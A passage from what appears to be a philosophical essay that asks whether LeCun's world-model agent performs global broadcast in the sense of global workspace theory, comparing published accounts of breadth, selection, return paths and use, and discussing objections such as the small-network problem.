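A return path lets modules that receive shared content also put content into the shared channel. The accounts differ on which modules need one.

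Dehaene and Naccache (2001) require connections in both directions between the neurons that represent a content and the workspace neurons, so that each group can keep the other active. Without such a loop, the content stays unconscious, however active its own neurons are. This requirement applies to the source of the content, not to modules that only receive it. Dehaene and Naccache also require an active representation, which rules out information stored only in connections. What a world model has learned about cups in general would not qualify, although its current prediction about a particular cup might.

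In Butlin and colleagues' account, GWT-3 requires the workspace to broadcast to all modules. These include the input modules, so information must flow back to them and influence their processing. A system can meet GWT-1 and GWT-2 without this feedback, with information flowing only forwards from several input modules through a narrow workspace to the outputs. Output modules, which turn the state of the workspace into behaviour, can be purely feedforward. On this account, every module that writes to the workspace must also read it, but some modules may only read.

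Tait, Rode and Bensemann's second marker is stricter about readers, because it requires several parts of the system to both read from the workspace and write to it. In VanRullen and Kanai's account, every module with an active connection to the workspace shapes its content and receives content from it. The translated copies also feed back into the workspace, and VanRullen and Kanai suggest that ignition may consist in this reverberation.

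### Use

A reader uses a content if changing that content would change what the reader contributes to the rest of the system. Use does not require a visible effect. A planner that keeps its plan after receiving a prediction of an upright cup is still using the prediction if a prediction of a tipping cup would have made it change the plan. Of the networks that read DreamerV3's model state, only the actor still uses it in this sense after training.

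Dennett argues most firmly that a content must actually be used, not just be available for use. He compares consciousness to fame. In his example, Jim's first novel is about to make him a celebrity, and he is due to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show. Then an earthquake destroys San Francisco and takes up the world's attention for a month. Jim has everything that normally leads to fame, but he does not become famous. Dennett thinks that a content with the potential for wide influence is likewise not conscious if it never has that influence. He calls the idea of being conscious of something for a few milliseconds, without any of the usual consequences, "covertly incoherent".

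This fits awkwardly with his claim, in the same paper, that global accessibility simply is consciousness. Something can be accessible without anyone accessing it. Perhaps he means accessibility together with its normal effects, but then his definition depends largely on those effects.

VanRullen and Kanai do not require every module to take up content for it to count as broadcast. In their example, the workspace translates the sight of a tiger into a plan for running away. The plan is available, but the person runs only if the motor module is connected at that moment. They point out that people do not say everything they think or act on every plan. Butlin and colleagues leave the matter open. They note that broadcast arguably has two stages, entry into the workspace and uptake by the modules, and that it is unclear which stage makes a state conscious.

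Tait and colleagues agree with Dennett and propose disrupting W to test whether it serves as a workspace. The disruption should predictably change more than one function while leaving the processes that generate candidates largely unchanged. If it impairs only one function, or none, W is not serving as a workspace.

### Three senses of "available"

Much of the disagreement about use comes from the word "available", which can mean at least three things. A content may be delivered, arriving at a module's input without any action by the module. It may be readable on request, so the module can fetch it with a query. Or it may be usable, in a form that the module's own operations can respond to.

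Content can be available in one of these senses but not another. If an engineer connected V-JEPA 2's predicted map to a speech module that had never learned to interpret such maps, the content would be delivered but not usable. A prediction in the short-term memory of LeCun's agent is readable on request but not delivered. In VanRullen and Kanai's workspace, content is translated into a disconnected module's own format, so it is in usable form but not delivered.

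The neuronal theory requires more than delivery. A word shown very briefly and then masked by another image can activate one circuit after another and influence later responses without the person seeing it. Dehaene and Naccache attribute this to activity that was too weak or too short to start a self-sustaining loop with the workspace. Dennett says that a content must last only long enough to become available to a variety of processes. That is sensible, but it doesn't specify a duration unless "available" is defined.

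Readability on request may also be too weak a criterion for broadcast. When people see a stimulus irrelevant to their task, scalp recordings show an electrical wave peaking at about 260 milliseconds, but not the later wave that often accompanies conscious perception. Mashour and colleagues discuss one interpretation in which the earlier wave marks information that is accessible, and the later one marks information that the person has actually accessed and is processing. They call the controversy unresolved. If that interpretation is right, their statement that "wide accessibility" constitutes conscious experience needs tightening, since information could be accessible without being conscious.

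GWT-3 fits all three senses. Butlin and colleagues write that every module must be able to take inputs from the workspace, which seems to require a working connection and a readable format. They do not say whether the connection must always be active or whether a module could open it when needed.

### Differences that would change a verdict

The table sets out what each account requires. "Silent" means that it states no requirement either way.

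| Account | Breadth | Common content | Selection | Return path | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baars in 1988 | The system as a whole | Implied | Yes | Silent | Silent |
| Dehaene and Naccache in 2001 | At least five kinds of system in humans | Yes, in the original format | Yes | Between the workspace and the content's source | Silent |
| Mashour and colleagues | "Many" in one place, "all" in another | Yes, but only loosely in the Bayesian version | Yes | Yes, between the workspace and the processors | Unclear |
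| Dennett | A matter of degree | Silent | Yes, by competition | Implied by "mutual accessibility" | Yes |
| Butlin and colleagues | All modules | Yes, in a common "language" | Yes, as a separate indicator | To the input modules | Left open |
| VanRullen and Kanai | All modules | Yes, after translation | Yes | Yes, for connected modules | Not required |
| Tait and colleagues | At least two functions | Yes, through one state W | Yes | Yes, for several readers | Yes |

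In the newer *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) looked for features that several theories share, and divided broadcast between two indicators. One is attentional competition, which creates a bottleneck for global availability. The other is information integration, which includes high mutual information between parts of the system, meaning that the state of one part reveals a good deal about the state of another. High mutual information alone is a poor guide to broadcast, because two modules that passively read the same prediction would also have it. Chandaria and colleagues therefore also want the parts to constrain one another. They treat a world model as a separate indicator and link it to predictive processing and higher-order theories rather than to global workspace theory. LeCun's agent could therefore get some credit for its world model whether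 or not it broadcasts the predictions.

Some of the differences in the table would never change a verdict about a machine. Selection can be part of broadcast or a condition for it, and the verdict is the same as long as both selection and broadcast are required. Whether the content is a translated copy or in its original format matters little if the modules reading it can interpret either. The rows also don't represent rival camps, since VanRullen and Kanai are among Butlin's co-authors.

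Published accounts differ on how widely information must be broadcast. Suppose that in one version of the kitchen robot, predictions, camera images and memories of past spills compete for a small shared state. The winner goes to a planner and a speech module, which both act on it and can both add candidates to the competition. If the shared state also persists and responds to the robot's goals, the robot meets all six of Tait, Rode and Bensemann's markers. It still fails GWT-3, because the module that processes the camera images cannot read the shared state.

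In another version of the robot, every module receives the winning content in a format it can interpret, but after training only the planner uses it. This robot satisfies GWT-3 as worded and VanRullen and Kanai's definition of broadcast. On Dennett's account, its predictions lack the wider effects that fame requires, as Jim did when the earthquake kept him from becoming famous.

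## The argument that a few fixed readers are enough

Someone who thinks that LeCun's agent globally broadcasts its predictions could argue as follows:

1. Global broadcast means that one content is available to many different systems.
2. How the content reaches those systems is an implementation detail. Even in the brain, the long-range connections are largely fixed in the short run.
3. Evaluation, action and memory are among the systems that workspace theorists name as receivers.
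4. LeCun's agent makes the predicted state available to its cost module, actor and short-term memory, so it globally broadcasts that state.

Some of what workspace theorists have written supports this argument. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes a passage in which Dehaene and Naccache describe information becoming available to "a variety of processes". Their examples are perceptual categorisation, long-term memorisation, evaluation and intentional action, and LeCun's agent has some counterpart to each. "A variety" is also a weaker requirement than "all modules", the wording of GWT-3.

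Premise 1 leaves out selection, which every published account requires. Even if selection doesn't matter, the argument is incomplete, because its conclusion follows only if three systems count as many.

### Fixed connections

The claim about the brain in premise 2 is fairly safe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, quote Juliani and colleagues as writing that "the neural anatomy of the brain is largely fixed". But Juliani and colleagues add that what counts as a module depends on activity across several brain regions at the time, and they require a workspace to interact with a changing set of modules. LeCun's planning loop probably fails that requirement because it uses the same modules at every step.

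The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the requirement with a thought experiment. They describe a conscious system whose workspace connects to different modules at different times. Engineers then give it permanent connections to all of them, though some are inactive at any given moment. It is hard to believe that the system would lose consciousness when the last connection was added, which suggests that permanent wiring is no obstacle to consciousness. But the thought experiment doesn't show that the system would stay conscious if every connection were always in use. In LeCun's planning loop, the connection from the world model to the cost module carries a prediction at every step.

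An early simulation from the neuronal theory helps to distinguish a network's connections from the signals they carry. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, simulated the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in another colour, such as "red" in green ink, and has to name the ink colour. Their network has four input units for words, four for ink colours and four units for naming responses. Direct one-to-one connections link each input unit to the matching response unit, and the connections from words are stronger because people read words more often than they name colours.

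The direct connections are enough for reading a word aloud, or for naming a colour when no word interferes. When the network has to name the ink colour of a conflicting word, the direct connections produce the wrong answer. The network makes errors for about 5 to 50 trials, until it finds a pattern of workspace activity that amplifies the colour units and suppresses the word units. With more practice, the direct connections adapt and the workspace activity disappears.

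This seems to count against premise 2, since the direct connections in the simulation represent processing that needs no workspace. But the connections to and from the workspace also exist from the start, so prior wiring doesn't distinguish the two routes. They differ in what they can do. The connection from the word "red" to its response can prompt only one answer, whereas workspace activity can change the contribution of many processors. LeCun's wiring is somewhere in between. The connection from the world model to the cost module can carry any state the world model can represent, whether a tipping cup or a slopping pan of soup, but all the cost module does with that state is score it.

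Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also contrast a workspace with a pairwise architecture, in which modules communicate directly instead of pooling their information in one place. Linking every pair of *n* modules in both directions takes *n*(*n* − 1) connections, while linking each module to and from a workspace takes 2*n*. Ten modules therefore need 90 connections without a workspace and 20 with one, while three modules need six either way. This makes Premise 2 most plausible for small systems, but these systems also need a workspace least, because wiring their modules directly takes no more connections.

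### Which systems read the prediction

Comparing LeCun's modules with the five types of processor in the 1998 model is the natural way to test premise 3. The table includes each type's one-word label from a later diagram by Dehaene and colleagues.

| Processors in the 1998 model | What they do | Nearest part of LeCun's agent | Does the predicted state reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception ("present") | Supply the current state of the world | Perception module | LeCun describes no such connection |
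| Long-term memory ("past") | Store and retrieve past percepts and events | Short-term memory | Yes, whole or as a list of changes |
| Evaluation ("value") | Give contents a positive or negative value | Cost module | Yes |
| Attention ("focusing") | Amplify some signals and weaken others | Configurator | LeCun does not specify |
| Motor control ("future") | Use contents to guide behaviour, including speech | Actor | Only in some versions |

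Only evaluation has a good match in LeCun's agent. A predicted spill can have a lasting effect on the agent by training the critic, but a short-term memory may not keep the prediction itself. So premise 3 is true of the systems that theorists name, but it is misleading about where LeCun's predictions go.

LeCun's agent also has no module for reporting what it predicts. In the 1998 model, reporting is part of motor control. The workspace connects to high-level motor and language circuits, so people can describe whatever is in it with words or gestures. Dehaene and Naccache regard the ability to report a content as a key sign that it is conscious. Reporting can't be a strict requirement, since they also apply the theory to other animals, but without it we can't use an important test for consciousness.

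The kitchen robot's lack of a speech module matters less than what its actor receives. If the actor has a trained policy that reads predicted states, an engineer could presumably train that policy to point at a cup that is about to tip, so the robot might manage without speech. An actor that receives only gradients couldn't learn to do this reliably, because it can't always tell a tipping cup from a slopping pan.

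Premise 1 requires "many different systems", so extra readers count only if they use the prediction differently. A thousand copies of the cost module would add readers but no new use for the prediction. The basic planner in LeCun's design has two uses for it, evaluation and storage, and a trained policy that reads predictions would add a third.

### What "global" could mean

LeCun's agent has five modules besides the world model, and the predicted state is certain to reach only two of them. If "global" means all modules, the agent does not perform global broadcast. If it means most modules, the answer depends on whether the actor includes a trained policy that reads predictions, which would bring the number of readers to three. It would be strange for the answer to depend on this policy, since LeCun suggests it only as a way to speed up planning.

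Like a count of readers, any definition based on a proportion of modules depends on how the designer divides up the system. If the designer merged the perception module into the world model, the prediction would reach a larger share of the modules, even though the robot would use it exactly as before.

If "global" means a fixed number of readers, it is also hard to find a principled reason for choosing any particular number. Tait and colleagues ask for two functions, while Dehaene and Naccache postulate at least five kinds of system for the human workspace.

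Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules. They assume that consciousness is a kind of information processing, and they use two methods to work out which features of a workspace are essential to consciousness. One is to ask what consciousness is useful for. Following Baars, they list four uses: picking out important information, keeping the agent's picture of the world consistent, applying several processors to one problem, and catching errors. They count a feature as essential if it plays a central role in explaining how a workspace helps with such tasks. They doubt that any of these tasks requires sending content back to every input module.

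Their other method is to imagine a conscious system without some feature and ask whether it would still be conscious. They think a person whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would still be conscious, and of far more, so a small capacity can't be essential. They reject the requirement that broadcast reach every module with a similar case, in which a module sends information to the workspace but receives none.

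They conclude that, if global workspace theory is correct, a system is conscious exactly when it meets four conditions:

- It has a set of modules that process information in parallel.
- The modules' representations compete to enter a workspace through a bottleneck, and both the activity of the modules and the state of the workspace influence which ones win.
- The workspace maintains and manipulates the representations, in part to make them more coherent.
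- The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many modules.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't give a number for the last condition, but one of their examples suggests it could be low. They describe a language agent, a program that uses a language model to act on its own beliefs and plans. Its workspace is connected to three modules, which handle perception, beliefs, and desires and plans. The workspace sends content back to the last two but not to perception, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that this is sufficient. If two readers out of three are sufficient, LeCun's agent has a reasonable claim to broadcasting widely enough. This example is probably the best published support for the argument.

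But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the language agents built by Park and colleagues are probably not conscious. These agents live in a simulated town called Smallville, and each keeps its observations, beliefs and plans in a single text file that it uses to reflect, plan and act. The two philosophers' reasons are that the agents may not have separate modules and that everything they perceive enters the file without competition. So even on a permissive account, a widely used record is not enough for consciousness.

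The method of imagining small changes also proves too much when applied to the number of readers. Suppose a conscious system broadcasts to a hundred modules and an engineer cuts one connection. The system would surely still be conscious. The same seems true after each further cut, so the reasoning eventually leads to a conscious system with no readers. Requiring "sufficiently many" readers avoids that conclusion, but the thought experiments can't show whether two are enough.

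### Very small workspaces

If a few readers are enough, some extremely simple systems will qualify. Herzog and colleagues raised this problem in 2007 as the small network argument, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call it the small model objection. In their version, two sensory neurons respond to different inputs and feed a workspace made of two more neurons, one that controls entry and one that processes what gets in. The processing neuron sends its output to a fifth neuron, which moves a robotic limb, and back to both sensory neurons. This system has three readers, as many as LeCun's agent has according to the argument, and it has no other modules. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that it comes close to meeting their conditions and that adding a few more neurons might be enough to meet them, yet it is implausible that such a system would be conscious.

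Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, describe an even simpler network, with two peripheral neurons and a small recurrent workspace. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, uses this network to show that global workspace theory has no agreed set of sufficient conditions. The network meets the functional criteria, but the theory's supporters generally don't accept that it is conscious. Dehaene and colleagues similarly cautioned in 1998 that their Stroop simulation was not meant as an exhaustive description of a conscious workspace.

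One reply is to require a minimum size. Doerig and colleagues answer that a network of millions of neurons all doing the same thing behaves like a single neuron. Requiring complexity doesn't obviously help either, since a network of fewer than ten neurons can be highly complex by many measures. Albantakis considers it unscientific to add such requirements just to avoid an uncomfortable result.

Another reply is to accept that the tiny network is minimally conscious. Albantakis works on integrated information theory, under which the simplest systems that meet its criteria are minimally conscious. This reply raises serious problems for workspace theorists. Doerig and colleagues argue that the brain contains billions of subsystems with the structure of a workspace, and that the immune system could qualify too. If so, workspace theorists who accept the reply would have to explain why a person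 seems to have only one consciousness. Albantakis adds that they have no principle for choosing between workspaces that overlap or are nested.

Naccache (2020), in *Hard but so valuable to define hard criteria for empirical theories*, argues that the neuronal version of the theory can solve the problem. Requiring particular features of the brain would exclude five neurons, but it might also exclude every machine. That would be awkward for Naccache, who, with Dehaene, now considers such details largely irrelevant to machines.

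Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have some sympathy with the objection and suggest that consciousness may need a further ingredient. They consider the abilities to represent, to think and to act as an agent. Another candidate is a point of view, meaning the ability to tell changes caused by one's own actions from other changes. A planning robot would meet the agency condition fairly well, and perhaps the point-of-view condition, because its world model predicts the effects of its own actions. Five neurons would meet these conditions poorly. The chemical plant controller is harder to exclude, since it also predicts the effects of its own adjustments.

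The small model objection is about consciousness, so the five neurons might still perform global broadcast without being conscious. Someone could likewise accept that LeCun's agent performs global broadcast without being conscious. But then global broadcast would no longer be enough to make a content conscious, and the conclusion about the agent would be much less interesting. Schwitzgebel similarly writes that, on the simplest version of global workspace theory, an autonomous vehicle with several input and output modules, a memory and a central hub would be conscious. Anyone who doubts this, he writes, can't straightforwardly accept that version.

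Workspace theorists developed their theory mainly to explain why some information in a person's brain is conscious and other information is not, which leaves open how far it applies to other systems. Albantakis describes two readings from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. On the cautious reading, global broadcast is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adult humans, and nothing follows about robots. On the ambitious reading, competition for a workspace and the capacity for global broadcast are evidence of consciousness in any system. The argument about LeCun's agent bears on consciousness only if something like the ambitious reading is right.

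### Degrees of breadth

Dehaene's view that content enters the workspace completely or not at all counts against the argument more than it may seem to. As Schwitzgebel points out, someone who holds this view can still allow modules to exchange some information unconsciously. A prediction sent from the world model to the cost module and the memory could be such an exchange, and reaching two modules would not by itself make it a broadcast.

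Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat access consciousness as a matter of degree, so a prediction available to several modules in LeCun's agent may be slightly access conscious, even if it falls far short of human standards.

The question of how similar a system must be to the human workspace may also have no exact answer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Birch, the philosopher Peter Carruthers, and Butlin and colleagues as raising this difficulty. Carruthers goes further and argues that there may be no fact of the matter about whether some animals are conscious. The same could be true of a robot with only some features of a workspace.

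This is compatible with all-or-nothing entry, because a content can enter a workspace abruptly even if it is unclear which systems have one. Dehaene and Naccache seem to accept both ideas. They expect each content to enter completely or not at all, but they also write of "some degree of consciousness" in machines. They discuss with approval Douglas Hofstadter's complaint that people treat consciousness as something a being either has or lacks. Albantakis disagrees about felt experience. She thinks it can be more or less rich, but that a system either has it or doesn't. Her objection is weaker against degrees of access, since information can clearly be available for some purposes and not for others.

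If global broadcast is a matter of degree, the V-JEPA 2 planner would rank low, because only the predictor itself and a distance calculation read its predictions. LeCun's basic planner would rank somewhat higher because it also stores its predictions, and a version with a trained policy that reads them would rank higher still. All three would rank far below a person who notices a tipping cup and can describe it, remember it, worry about the carpet or reach out to catch it.

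## Selection and new availability

The case against treating LeCun's wiring as global broadcast rests mainly on two arguments. The contrast argument starts from the question that global workspace theory answers, namely why people are conscious of some information but not the rest. The flexibility argument starts from the usefulness of broadcast, which lets modules cooperate on tasks nobody foresaw.

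### The contrast argument

Consciousness researchers often compare a case where someone is aware of something with a closely matched case where they are not. Baars and McGovern (1996), in *Cognitive views of consciousness*, call this "treating consciousness as a variable". In one experiment, people count one team's passes in a video of a ball game, and many fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives the workspace explanation that, without broadcast, the information about the gorilla stays unavailable for report.

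Binocular rivalry is an even clearer example. When a researcher shows a different picture to each eye, the viewer's experience alternates between the two. The pictures stay the same, so the input can't explain the change. According to the theory, the experience switches when the other picture gains access to the workspace.

Nothing in LeCun's planning loop corresponds to this change. Suppose the kitchen robot compares a fast plan, in which the cup tips, with a slow one, in which it stays upright. The cost module reads both predictions over the same connection. The V-JEPA 2 planner made about 8,000 predictions for each action and passed every one to the same distance calculation. If reaching the fixed readers were enough for global broadcast, such a robot would broadcast every future it considered, including thousands it rejected immediately. The theory could then not distinguish conscious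 predictions from unconscious ones, because all of them would reach the same readers.

This argument is easy to overstate, because some information does reach more of the agent than other information does. The encoder's intermediate results stay inside it, whereas the predicted state can go to several modules. A defender could say that this is all the contrast the theory needs. People also have some processing that is permanently private, such as the computations that keep them upright.

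But in LeCun's agent the division is fixed by the kind of signal, so it can't explain cases like rivalry, where the same picture is conscious at one moment and not at the next. In the language model that Dehaene and Naccache discuss, by contrast, a running count of characters enters the widely shared representation only when a task requires it.

Another reply is that a content could have global reach even if every other content had it too. Comparing lit rooms with dark ones may be how people find out what lamps do, but a lamp that is always on still gives light. This reply seems right, and it means that the contrast argument can't show that the predicted state has too few readers. The argument does show that the planning loop sends its predictions on without selecting among them, and every published account of the workspace requires selection.

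### A workspace without limits

Selection may not be essential to consciousness, however. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini imagine a person who can hold ten thousand items in working memory, and they call this person "superconscious". One could also imagine a person whose workspace takes in everything the brain's modules produce. If that person would still be conscious, a system could be conscious without selection, and the contrast argument would be much weaker.

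Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't go that far. Their conditions include competition for entry, and they point out that attention could operate in a workspace of any size. But their method doesn't seem to limit how far the workspace can expand. If going from seven items to ten thousand doesn't extinguish consciousness, going to a million presumably doesn't either, and a large enough workspace would leave nothing out.

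Even if the person with an unlimited workspace would be conscious, this does little to support the case for LeCun's agent. The example is persuasive because the person could still talk about, remember and reason with each of the ten thousand items. The kitchen robot may have thousands of predictions, but it can do very little with any of them.

### The flexibility argument

Dehaene and Naccache write that conscious access evolved so that the brain's processors could "flexibly assemble to perform novel tasks". In 2001, they had already listed new combinations of operations among the things that people need consciousness to do. If broadcast is for this, a system that connects only the modules its designer expected to work together seems not to serve that purpose.

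Suppose the kitchen robot's owner adds a speech module that can describe what the camera sees, then asks the robot to warn people before it spills anything. The world model can predict the spill and the speech module can produce the warning, but LeCun's design doesn't connect them. In a robot with a workspace, both modules would already be connected to the shared channel, so the prediction could reach the speech module even though nobody had planned for warnings.

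Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish a workspace from a pairwise architecture, in which modules communicate directly. LeCun's agent is closer to a pairwise architecture, though an incomplete one. Its modules exchange different kinds of message over separate connections, and no common channel carries them all.

Direct wiring can be flexible, since a complete pairwise architecture would let any module reach any other. But adding a module to such a network of six would require 12 new connections, compared with two in a workspace, and some part of the system would have to learn to interpret an unfamiliar format at the receiving end of each of the 12.

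In VanRullen and Kanai's proposed workspace, the shared space translates between modules, even those whose contents rarely occur together. In their example, no particular smell goes with a given state of a video game, yet people readily understand the remark that a player's position stinks. They think that, with enough modules, the possible combinations are almost limitless. Forming these combinations takes time and effort, because the system has to put them together one step at a time.

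The order in which modules run also matters. *Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues, 2025) compares a workspace with a pipeline, where each module passes its result to a fixed successor. In a workspace, the system selects one result and broadcasts it, the modules respond, and the system selects again. Depending on which results it selects, it can run its modules in any order. Two modules can run in 32 orders over five steps. A pipeline with a separate branch for every order would need 62 module copies (2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), while a workspace needs only the two modules and a way to select results.

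Nakanishi and colleagues describe a robot exploring a room. It starts by detecting objects and planning the shortest route, but keeps bumping into people. With a workspace, it could share this problem among its modules and bring in a module for detecting humans while it plans. If someone then gave it a new instruction, it could bring in speech recognition and rearrange its work again. This is a thought experiment, not a test of a working robot. A programmer could get some of the same flexibility by adding switches to a pipeline, although a switch that can send any module's result to any other module already provides much of what a workspace does.

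They also suggest that broadcast would help a robot learn shortcuts. A memory module that receives each broadcast can record the order in which they occur. If broadcast A led to B and then to C, the module can propose C as soon as A returns, so the system reaches C in two cycles instead of three. The memory module needs no special connection to the modules that produced A, B and C. LeCun's agent also has a shortcut, a policy that learns to imitate completed plans, but the designer has to connect that policy to the states it will read.

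One of two good objections to the flexibility argument is that LeCun's agent is flexible in another way. If the cost changes, the same planning loop will find actions that no one programmed. Dawid and LeCun (2023) write in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that the configurator lets the agent switch tasks by configuring all the other modules. A kitchen robot could learn to carry soup or eggs without any new connections, as long as the task still only required predicting states and scoring them. It would need new connections only when a task required a new combination of modules, as the spoken warning does.

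The other objection is that broadcast can be useful for flexibility without being defined by it. A robot might broadcast its predictions widely and never meet a task that needs a new combination. The flexibility argument therefore can't require the robot to perform new tasks, only that its wiring would let modules without a dedicated connection exchange content if a task required it.

### Three kinds of new availability

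Workspace theorists describe conscious content as newly available to the rest of the system. This could mean that an old connection carries a new message, a gate opens a closed connection, or content reaches a module that previously had no link to its source. The kitchen robot example illustrates how much these differ.

| What is new | Example with the tipping cup | In LeCun's planning loop? |
|---|---|---|
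| The content on an existing connection | The cost module receives a prediction of a tipping cup just after one of an upright cup | Yes, at every step |
| An open gate to an existing reader | A closed connection to the speech module opens because a spill is likely | Only if the configurator works this way |
| A reader with no link to the source | The speech module receives the prediction although no connection runs to it from the world model | No |

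New content on an existing connection is too weak a criterion for new availability. The wire from a thermostat to a boiler carries a new signal every time the room cools down. By this criterion, almost any changing signal would be newly available, and the speech module would still have no information about the cup.

An open gate is closer to what workspace theorists mean. VanRullen and Kanai describe attention as able to "break existing connections or create new ones", which it does by temporarily linking a module to its copy in the workspace and later releasing it. The route is always in the program, and attention determines whether anything passes along it. A kitchen robot could have such a gate between its world model and its speech module, and the gate could open only for likely spills. The prediction would then be available to speech at some times and not at others, which is the variation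 the contrast argument requires.

But a single gate on a single connection gives the robot only one new ability, such as warning people about spills. The designer would have to foresee the need for that ability and build a gated connection from the world model to the speech module.

If true broadcast had to reach modules with no previous link of any kind, the brain would not qualify, because its wiring is also fixed in the short run and only the signals it carries change.

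This reply answers the demand for new physical connections, but it doesn't successfully defend LeCun's planning loop. The flexibility argument requires a reader with no *dedicated* link to the source. If the world model and the speech module both have permanent connections to a shared channel, the prediction can travel between them over those connections, which creates a new pairing without new wiring. In LeCun's loop, the connections run directly from one module to a chosen partner, so changing what they carry can't create a new pairing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's system with permanent connections to all its modules has wiring that allows new pairings.

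### Whether the agent selects anything

A defender of LeCun's agent might accept that broadcast requires selection and argue that the agent already has it. The design discards information in at least three places: the encoder ignores details, the planner rejects most plans, and the configurator sets the agent up for one task instead of another.

Selection in the workspace theorists' sense requires more than reducing information. Dehaene (2026) describes many processors working in parallel, with only one coalition at a time sending its output to the workspace. The other coalitions still exist, and one of them could have been selected instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, following Baars, explain that someone absorbed in one conversation may still become aware of another if something important or emotional comes up in it. A useful test is therefore whether the excluded content was present in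 the system as a candidate and could have been selected in other circumstances.

The encoder mostly fails this test. LeCun's preferred type of world model, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a representation of the future instead of the future itself. Meta AI explains that training pushes the representation of a video segment to be both informative about that segment and easy to predict from what came before. These aims conflict, so the encoder may drop whatever is hard to predict. LeCun (2026) contrasts this with models that predict every pixel and produce blurry pictures.

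The exact pattern of light on the coffee may therefore never appear in the kitchen robot's representation. It would be missing because of earlier training, not because the tipping cup was selected over it on this occasion. The robot couldn't represent it even if it became important, whereas a person who fails to see the gorilla can see it on the next viewing. One could rightly say that details compete for space in the representation during training, but that competition determines what the robot will be able to represent at all.

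The planner's choice of actions looks much more like a competition. Many candidate plans are present at once, one wins, and a different cost could have produced a different winner. In a workspace, though, content is selected first and then becomes widely available. Here the cost module has to read the predicted states to choose between plans, so the readers get the content before the selection. Afterwards, the winning actions go to the effectors, and LeCun describes no step that sends the winning prediction to the other modules.

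An engineer could add the missing step by sending the best plan's predicted state to every module. But the lowest-cost future is usually the one in which nothing goes wrong. The robot would broadcast the prediction of an upright cup and discard the prediction of a tipping cup along with the rejected plan, even though people nearby would most want to know about the tipping cup. A selection mechanism for broadcast would need to be able to select predictions because they are alarming, even if the robot does not intend to make them come true.

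The configurator is the most promising candidate. For each task, it prepares the perception module to extract what is relevant, perhaps the level of liquid when the robot is carrying cups and the position of stains when it is wiping the counter. Unlike the encoder's training, this preparation can change from one minute to the next. The single world model is also a scarce resource, since tasks have to take turns using it.

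LeCun links this scarcity to consciousness. A forum thread, *Yann LeCun on GI and much ballyhooed "consciousness"*, reproduces his speculation that people have a configurator because they have only one world model, and that with enough world models "we wouldn't need consciousness". Limited capacity also forces a choice in workspace theory, but there the contents compete to reach the other modules, rather than tasks competing to use the world model.

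The configurator also covers only half of what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require. They want the workspace's current state to influence what enters it, which is roughly what task settings do, but they also want strong signals from the modules to be able to enter despite that influence. If a child runs into the kitchen while the robot is carrying the tray, something has to override the current task settings. The configurator receives input from every other module, so a builder could provide for this. LeCun doesn't say how, and nothing in his description guarantees that an urgent prediction would reach more modules than a routine one.

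### Blackboards and broadcasts

Perhaps the agent's short-term memory could serve as the shared channel. It stores predicted states, and an engineer could let every module query it. This would resemble a blackboard, an old artificial intelligence design in which several programs write to and read from a common store.

Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, argues that a blackboard, unlike a global workspace, is passive, so modules must keep checking it for anything they need. Shang's own system is a group of language-model agents with different roles. The system sends each change in the shared state to every agent as a signal to act. One agent generates ideas, another scores them from −5 to +5, and a third chooses a winner, which goes into the shared memory before the next round.

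Shang writes that agents start working when they find the shared content relevant, but he also describes an engine that runs the same phases in the same order in every round. That fixed order leaves the agents less freedom to respond than his contrast suggests. The Conscious Turing Machine, Blum and Blum's mathematical model of the workspace, is a simpler example of sending. In the account of the gorilla experiment in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, the machine first broadcasts to all its processors the instruction to count passes, whether or not any of them had requested it.

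If the kitchen robot's speech module polls the memory every hundredth of a second, it will find a new prediction almost as soon as it would if the prediction were sent to it. The content of its queries matters more than this small delay. LeCun's memory returns the stored values that best match a query, so a speech module that queries it about the person talking may get back their name and position but nothing about the cup. Polling works well when a module already has a reason to look for the information, but the spill warning depends on information the module didn't request.

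A blackboard also lets different modules read different things at the same time. In Smallville, each agent's memory file takes in everything, and a retrieval function then ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance to the situation. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that this is "an information bottleneck of sorts", but it limits what leaves the memory, and they want a bottleneck that limits what enters it.

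Their proposed redesign uses much the same ranking, but applies it at the entrance to the workspace rather than at the exit. For example, a competition function picks the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 highest-ranked beliefs, desires and plans, and only these 50 items can enter. All readers then have the same limited set to work from, which makes it much easier for them to cooperate on one problem. The same item could come top in either design, but ranking at the exit can give each reader a different selection.

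LeCun's short-term memory is closer to the Smallville file. He describes what it stores and how the world model queries it, but he doesn't describe any competition for a place in it. If every module had access to this memory, each could retrieve information about the tipping cup on request. To resemble a workspace, the memory would also need a way to select what enters it and a way to alert modules that had not sent a query.

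### Shanahan's robot

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan designed a planning loop first and then added a workspace to it, which makes his system useful here. *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace* (Shanahan, 2006) starts from the idea that thinking is an internal simulation of interacting with the world. Shanahan argues that this could explain what people think about, but not why some brain processes are conscious and others aren't, so he uses global workspace theory to make that distinction.

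His original design has two loops. In the outer loop, the robot sees something and a reactive system proposes a response, but a veto can hold it back. In the inner loop, one area predicts what the robot would see if it took the proposed action. Another area, modelled on the amygdala, evaluates the predicted view and makes the action more or less likely. If the action becomes attractive enough, the veto lifts and the robot acts.

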